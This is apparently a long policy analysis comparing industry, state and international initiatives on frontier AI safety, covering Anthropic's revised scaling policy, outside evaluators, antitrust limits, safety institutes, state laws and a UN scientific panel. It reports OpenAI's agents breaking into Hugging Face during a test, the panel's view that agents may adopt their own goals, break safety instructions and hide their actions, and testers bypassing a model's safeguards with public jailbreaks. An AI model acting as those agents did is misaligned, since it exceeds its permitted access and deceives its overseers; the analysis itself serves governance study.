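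At most one company can have a significant lead at a time. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new rule and the two best models were close in ability, nobody would have to pause, however dangerous the models were. The new condition is also harder to check. Anthropic can examine its own safeguards, but it can only judge whether it has a lead by guessing how good its rivals' unreleased models are.

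A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which would make nobody safer. But pressure from rivals was also the main reason to want a fixed promise.

Anthropic did not need the consent of any government, customer or competitor to rewrite the policy, and doing so did not break the policy, which allowed for revisions. An analyst who compares the company's conduct only with the current text may therefore find full compliance in a year when it withdrew its most demanding promise. The analyst can avoid this by keeping every version and comparing each decision with the one in force that day.

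### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarised its plan: outside evaluators with permanent access to check safety measures, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduced a post in which Amodei promised them "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

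Giving outside testers the same access as employees would be a large change. Testers usually get a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time before its release. With an employee's access, they might also read internal discussions, follow a training run and examine models that the company never sells. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an outsider would need this kind of access to notice such a problem early.

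Evaluators with access are still not necessarily independent. Each company made its pledge separately, so it presumably chooses its own evaluators, and its contract with them will determine what they may publish. The company could use the contract to delay a critical report or cut parts of it. Some cuts are reasonable, because details about a model's weapons-related capabilities could help people cause harm. A fair contract might let the company remove dangerous details but not the evaluator's conclusions.

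Developers may also have few evaluators to choose from. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion of the September pledges, included among its topics the "monopoly on trust" of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. If every developer relies on METR, a company that falls out with it has no obvious replacement, and METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access. Fladgate reported that Musk suggested competing developers test one another's models before release. They have the expertise, but each would also have an interest in finding faults in its rivals' models and learning their secrets.

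Others have since tried to make outside checks mandatory. The White House task force has told the accord's signatories to hire outside auditors, although the auditors may visit rather than stay on site. In Congress, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two other bills rely on independent verification organisations. Some employees of AI companies are organising across firms to hold their chief executives to the September commitments, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* noted. The public can learn whether evaluators are already at work inside Anthropic or OpenAI only from the companies or the evaluators.

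### The case for private governance

Despite these weaknesses, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a system of private governance in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking.

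One argument for this is expertise. Ball argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as alignment research, defence against jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests.

Ball also doubts that ordinary regulators can keep up with developers, who change their models almost every week. He points out that lawmakers wrote some legal thresholds before "reasoning" models existed. Those thresholds missed the new models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He concludes that rules should apply to companies rather than to individual models.

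Private governance may also cross borders more easily. A company can introduce a safeguard on the same day in every country where it operates, while each state has to ratify a treaty separately. Ball expects the practices of leading developers to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

Ball's scheme still gives the state an important job, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with a smaller role for government. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch it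 by early 2027, without government oversight.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan. The new authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies carry out their voluntary promises and certify auditors. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but that proposal stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the details may change.

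The companies' model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The comparison overstates the new body's authority, because a standards body without legal backing cannot make anyone join.

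### Conflict of interest, competition and exit

Private bodies need money, and the developers they check are the most likely to provide it. If several bodies compete, a developer can look for the most lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. Government oversight should help, because a body that could lose its authorisation has a reason to be strict. But officials would have to tell a strict check from a lenient one, which takes some of the expertise that government is said to lack. Defenders can reply that supervising a checker is easier than doing all the checking. For example, a government agency might repeat a small sample of the tests.

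Competition between developers is harder to deal with. Anthropic's revision of its own policy shows that a voluntary rule may not survive it. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Zuckerberg, by contrast, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, as Fladgate reported. That is plausible when an unsafe product would drive away the company's own customers, but less so when the victims are strangers, because the company may never have to pay for their losses.

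A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme, or never join. Ball's answer is to protect participants from lawsuits for as long as they stay, but this incentive weakens as the oversight demands more. Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay $5 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection is then worth about $100 million a year, so the developer would accept oversight that costs $40 million. But if the private body asks it to delay a new model by a month, and the delay would cost $300 million in sales, the developer would save money by leaving.

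The liability protection in Ball's scheme covers only misuse by customers. No customer caused the break-in at Hugging Face, so the scheme would not have shielded OpenAI from a claim over it. This limit seems right, since a developer that stays liable for what its own agents do has a reason to contain them. But it also means the reward for joining has little to do with loss of control.

The planned standards authority may also have a problem with exclusion. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) are unlikely to face its first round of evaluations, though the authority may evaluate them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that its standards will become a barrier to new competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem,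 because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to respond to public concern.

### Why competition law limits joint promises

Leading developers could relieve competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may delay its own model for any reason, but if rivals agree to delay theirs, customers lose the better product they would have had under competition.

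An agreement between competitors to limit competition can be illegal even if they made it out of concern for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot defend a restriction under antitrust law by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

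On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made paid subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. According to the article, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

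Much may depend on whether those replies amount to an agreement. Public praise for an essay is weaker evidence of one than a signed plan with dates. Joint action would be easier to prove if the same companies met regularly in a standards body, although agreeing on how to test a model is quite different from agreeing on when to release it.

Amodei anticipated the difficulty and asked the US government in the essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said officials would not need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption. Fladgate reported that Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", where established companies use rules to keep newcomers out.

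Developers can reduce the antitrust risk without a waiver. The Frontier Model Forum's members worked with their lawyers to limit their agreement to security and public safety. Ball thinks a third party, either a government or a private governance body, has to handle this kind of exchange, because direct sharing between companies could break antitrust law. Neither method clearly permits companies to decide jointly to slow down. A government order might permit a joint slowdown, since each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. The SAFE AI Act would allow a federal agency to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

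### When a company policy is not international

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a company policy rather than an international initiative, even though Anthropic sells Claude in many countries and the policy covers the model wherever customers use it. Similarly, a carmaker's brake standard applies in every country where it sells cars, but that does not make the standard an international agreement.

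Anthropic's policy places duties only on Anthropic, so the company's worldwide sales do not make the policy an international initiative. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Those commitments are an international initiative, and Anthropic's policy is one company's way of carrying them out. Counting both the commitments and every signatory's framework would count the same promise many times and make industry look far more active across borders than it is.

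Joint plans by companies from one country need similar care. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that China Daily, a state newspaper, objected to Amodei's proposal, saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". China Daily has an obvious interest in the argument, but the point is fair, and it also applies to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members on its mid-2025 list were all American. The Forum still belongs in an international comparison because the attackers and jailbreaks it deals with cross borders.

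## State-led initiatives and how they work

Governments have three main ways to make AI safer across borders. They sign declarations with one another, set up bodies that test models, and pass laws that foreign developers must also follow. A developer can ignore a declaration and refuse to work with a testing body, but it has to obey a law or leave the market.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the summits after it

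At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to identify the risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop national policies, which could differ. They also said developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test their own models.

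Nobody checks whether the signatories keep these promises, and a government that does nothing faces no penalty. The declaration mattered mostly because two rival powers signed the same description of the danger.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went further, agreeing to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul statement. AI companies made their own pledges at the same summit.

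The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped the thresholds. Its declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the declaration did not adequately address national security, so its refusal was not a vote against safety.

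The United States and Britain signed again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, but "Safe and Trusted AI" was only one of the summit's seven themes. The two countries probably returned partly because the summit asked for so little. The series has kept Bletchley's regular meetings and the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, but it has lost the focus on catastrophic harm.

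### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), listed almost identical commitments, although the American account used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one used "AI".

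Neither the US nor China has explained how their incident channel will work. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

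Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what kinds of incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel seems better suited to accidents, because a government that ordered an attack has little reason to report it.

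Triolo also explained that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's servers, the company would have to notice and tell the US government, and an official would have to decide that the break-in was serious enough, before anyone could use the channel to warn China.

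The American half of this system is still incomplete. Aydogan reported that the October directive on incident reports named no penalties. Jay Clayton, who heads the government's AI task force, said that month that establishing how companies report incidents was a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force's charter also includes examining whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days from its creation to advise the president, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

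The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters. Senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks there would cover shared testing methods as well as the alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

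At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but they announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted. The meeting did produce one new principle, which Bessent described on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

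The broader of these rules would require a person to take part when a drone picks a target, while the narrower one might only require a person to approve the campaign. Without a joint text, nobody outside the talks can tell which rule the two presidents accepted. Xi's public request was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that he asked for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

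Nobody has announced a way to check compliance with either the channel or the military principle, and neither carries a penalty. But if a government hid a serious incident, the other side might stop sharing its own incidents.

### How a government body tests a model

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, usually by asking developers for access. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let it evaluate models before release and study them afterwards.

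Next, the developer gives the testers a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers want this because a refusal can hide an ability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still have the information, and a new jailbreak might elicit it.

CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Experts from other government agencies can take part, and some testing happens in classified settings. This gives government testing an advantage over company testing, because a government can use secret knowledge about weapons that it would not give to a developer.

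Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards. When the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, the American team got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The institutes published the results in a joint report.

Most of CAISI's work is harder to track. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but the government has not disclosed the terms of its agreements with AI companies. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can apparently release a model even after a bad result.

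President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a more formal review. The National Security Agency and other agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order asks developers of those models to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

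The order does not require companies to obtain a licence or take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but stressed how much machinery it builds. A later government could make the review compulsory without designing a new one. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

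### Three institutes compared

Britain's institute is the best funded of these, with about £66 million a year. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts American funding for AI measurement at NIST at a combined $55 million, and CAISI is only part of that work. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
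| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Money | About £66 million a year | Part of a combined $55 million | C$10 million a year on average |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | No agreements announced at launch |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None at launch |

Government power over developers explains the differences in access better than funding does. CAISI has fewer resources than the British institute, but most leading developers are American, and the US government can restrict what they sell abroad, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A developer that refuses CAISI access therefore displeases a government that can hurt it in other ways. Britain has less of this power, so it has to offer something developers want, such as skilled testers who find flaws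 before attackers do.

Canada has more difficulty with both. Open-weight models are the obvious starting point for a small institute, because it can download and test them without permission. They may be less dangerous than the unreleased models that worry governments most, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### The network of institutes and its new name

Smaller institutes can also share the work. Governments agreed in Seoul to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

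The members mainly work together by testing the same models and comparing methods. In an early exercise, institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Such joint testing is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and few developers have staff who can check every language. However, the network cannot require members to share their results or developers to supply models.

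Some of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The United States replaced "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation" in its institute's name that June. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

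Governments still appear to care about safety despite the new names. CAISI continues to examine models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, which are central to misuse. The names do reflect a change in what governments were willing to say in public, and they may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

### What American state laws demand

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It can also apply to foreign companies that do business in California.

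A large developer has to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it has to publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. If it discovers a critical safety incident, it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. It also has to send that office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

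Under California's SB 53, a developer sets its own safety limits, and the state can punish it for failing to follow them. Anthropic can still weaken a promise if it rewrites its policy again, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Across the five stages of control, the state deserves a full point each for setting the agenda and for enforcement. It might get half a point for writing the rules, none for carrying them out, since companies choose their own safeguards, and 0.3 for monitoring. With the stages weighted equally, the state scores 0.56 and industry 0.44, compared with 0.14 and 0.66 respectively under the White House Accord. Enforcement accounts for 0.20 of the 0.42 difference between the state's two scores, more than any other stage.

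New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but stricter on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and the act creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 also places duties on frontier developers. A company subject to several state laws has good reason to write one framework that meets the strictest requirements and use it everywhere, so a state law can affect users in other countries.

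However, the computing threshold limits how far these laws reach. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). For DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold in SB 53 is about 30 times higher. A capable foreign model could therefore have millions of users in California while its developer has no duties under the law.

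### How China's rules differ

China's rules give the state more control, and they apply earlier. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online content, runs the process.

The main concern is what the model tells people. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and leaks of business secrets. In one part of the test, at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

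A governance framework that Chinese officials updated in September 2025 also addresses loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. They therefore do not cover testing inside the company, where the American incidents of 2026 began. SB 53 does require large developers to report on those internal risks.

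A foreign developer that serves people in mainland China has to follow the Chinese measures, and the authorities can have its service blocked if it doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so the rules have little effect on them. The Chinese state would score higher than California on control, but that would not show that China does more about catastrophic risk, because the scores do not measure what a state uses its control for.

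### Legal force and public authority

The strongest argument for putting states in charge is that only they can punish a developer that refuses to cooperate. A state can also claim to act for people who never chose to use AI but may be harmed by it. Voters have no say over who runs a company such as Anthropic, but they can remove a government that handles the risk badly.

People can easily overestimate how much existing laws constrain developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, and a far smaller share of the market leaders' revenue. The fine alone will not persuade a developer to delay a profitable model. Supporters can reply that a proven violation also damages a company's reputation and helps people who sue it, and that lawmakers can raise a fine more easily than they can pass a new law.

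A voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. A specialist quoted in CPO Magazine said that voluntary cybersecurity frameworks "gain teeth" when insurers, auditors and government buyers start to expect them. The same could happen with CAISI's tests if federal agencies bought only models that had been through them.

### Access and capture

Government testers depend on the companies they test for access to their models. Under the June order, developers can choose whether to take part, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* noted. An institute that publishes a harsh report may get less time with the next model, or an older version of it. That risk can make the institute more careful about what it publishes, even if no company threatens it.

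This dependence makes an agency more likely to be captured, or to end up serving the industry it is supposed to watch. CAISI is an obvious candidate for capture because NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government", and it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. Its agreements are also meant to inform officials about international AI competition, so it might hesitate to recommend a delay that would help a Chinese rival.

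None of this shows that companies have captured CAISI. Developers also need CAISI, because it can test for weapons risks using secret knowledge that they lack. Governments could reduce the danger of capture by legally requiring developers to give testers access, as the EU's AI Act does for some models, and by moving testers out of departments that promote the industry. They could also publish every result after removing dangerous details. Legally required access seems the most important of these changes, because testers could then publish unfavorable results without losing access.

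### Rivalry and elections

A state that fears losing to another may relax its own rules. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, after Shenzhen, Trump said the United States and China could establish safeguards together but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

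Rivals can still cooperate where both would lose from a disaster. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. McGuire himself thinks that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But the hotline only carried messages, and it would be much harder for either country to let the other inspect its AI laboratories.

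State-led initiatives are also vulnerable to elections. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By mid-2026 his administration had introduced measures that matched much of what it had cancelled, as the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* observed, but the new measures were voluntary. One security executive quoted in CPO Magazine attributed the change less to voters than to Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability.

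State laws face a similar threat from the federal government. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposal to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome. Congress had not enacted the proposal by the time of the June order, but if it did, parts of SB 53 could stop applying without a vote in California.

Defenders of state control can reply that CAISI has kept testing models through a change of president, a new name and a renegotiation of its agreements. Companies also reverse themselves, and more easily, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A statute is usually harder to undo than an executive order or a company policy, because a legislature has to vote publicly to repeal it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the new task force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

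### Mistaking a supply-chain pact for a safety initiative

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The agreement is meant to secure AI supply chains. It looks like a safety initiative because governments signed it, it concerns AI and it uses the word "secure".

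An editorial in The National, a newspaper published in the United Arab Emirates, listed the declaration alongside a pledge to protect children from untested AI models and another pledge on trustworthy AI. It presented all three as responses to the challenge of regulating AI.

The declaration aims to protect the AI industry from hostile states and shortages, whereas a safety initiative protects people from what AI systems do or help others to do. Its signatories want to guard the goods, software, knowledge and infrastructure behind AI against theft, smuggling, disruption and economic pressure. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that they plan five working groups, on subjects including AI adoption and supply-chain cooperation.

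Better protection against theft also reduces misuse, because thieves who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it for attacks. One of the five groups will deal with "SI security and resilience" and might take up model testing later. An analyst can record this overlap with safety and revisit it when the group has a work plan. Until then, counting the declaration would add ten countries to the total for state-led safety, even though it requires no developer to test or contain a model.

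The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent defended American dominance on safety grounds, saying that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about the effect, but by that argument almost any measure that helps one country's AI industry could count as a safety initiative. The analyst should again ask what the measure requires anyone to do about misuse or loss of control.

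## Initiatives led by international bodies and how they work

Countries with no frontier developer and no part in the talks between the United States and China mostly have to work through an international body to influence how developers make AI safe. Such a body can advise governments, bring them together, collect reports from companies, set technical standards or bind states with a treaty. So far, international bodies have often advised governments on AI safety and brought them together to discuss it, but they have almost never bound states with a treaty.

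### Two scientific assessments

Governments can get expert advice on the dangers of AI from two international sources. The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
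|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | The British government chose the chair, who chooses the writers | The General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General proposes |
| Who can change the text | The writers, after comments from experts whom about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate | The Panel's members |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Non-military AI, including its benefits |
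| Published by autumn 2026 | An interim report (May 2024), two short updates (autumn 2025) and two full reports (January 2025 and February 2026) | A preliminary report (July 2026) and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in (September 2026) |

Governments do not have to approve the text in either case. They do have to approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which they go through line by line. This makes the summaries cautious and slow to produce, but it also makes them awkward for a government to reject later.

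The UN Panel is cautious for another reason. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said the members required a broad scientific consensus before they included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members come from 37 countries, so a finding they broadly agree on is hard to dismiss as one country's view. But the panel may leave out a new danger that only a few specialists have noticed.

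The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* lists the preliminary report's seven themes. They include healthcare, the economy and culture, so misuse and loss of control take up only part of the report. The Panel's September brief, released about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, focuses much more closely on AI safety.

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, named three conditions for loss of control in the press release on the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They are a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present in July.

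The Panel's members offer two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better-sealed test environments would solve most of the problem if only the first explanation were true, but a more capable agent might plan a way around those barriers if the second is true. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

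Governments and companies have no obligations to the Panel. It cannot require developers to hand over documents, so it relies on what OpenAI and outside investigators choose to publish, and no one checks whether governments follow its advice. The UN's member states have delegated a small amount of power to the experts, who can publish without the states' approval.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. He is one of the most cited researchers in the field and an obvious choice for both jobs, but because he has a leading role in both, agreement between the two assessments is not fully independent confirmation.

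### Meetings in Geneva and Bridgetown

The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN member states can discuss the Panel's findings with companies, researchers and civil society. The first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Delegates received the preliminary report only a few days before it. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

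Governments do not negotiate rules at the Dialogue. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion in writing. Governments take on no obligations by attending, so there is no compliance to monitor and no breach to penalize.

The Bridgetown summit of November 2026 was smaller and more focused on safety. Head Topics reported that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned for pledges and calls to action rather than a negotiated outcome. They also kept military uses of AI off the agenda, as the General Assembly had done for the Global Dialogue.

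At the summit, Guterres explained what his proposed risk management framework might do. According to WAM, he wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, share lessons from serious incidents and get better at testing AI in local conditions. He also called for "credible, independent oversight mechanisms". The technical proposals are more realistic than the call for oversight. If testers in Kenya and Singapore define a serious incident the same way, they can use each other's reports without either government giving up any power.

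Many countries could not use such a framework yet because they lack the people to act on a warning about a rogue agent. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, which would help those countries more than another declaration would.

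The second roundtable at the Bridgetown summit was about access, inclusion and languages. A minister from the United Arab Emirates spoke there about cultural heritage and presented her country's Falcon models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). These topics have little to do with misuse or loss of control, but developing countries fear missing the benefits of AI, and fewer of them would attend a safety summit that ignored that fear.

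### From questionnaire to published report

An international body can go further than holding meetings by asking developers to report publicly on their safety work. The G7 laid the basis for this in October 2023, under Japan's presidency, with the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These include testing models before release, dealing with incidents afterwards and reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. The code is voluntary, and at first nobody collected evidence about who followed it.

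The G7 then asked the OECD to build a reporting framework, which companies tried out in 2024 and the OECD launched in February 2025. An organisation first decides to take part and registers on the OECD's website. It then fills in a questionnaire with seven sections:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks
2. How it manages them and protects its information
3. What it publishes about its advanced AI systems
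4. How it governs itself and handles incidents
5. How it helps people recognise AI-generated content
6. What it spends on safety research
7. How it serves wider human interests

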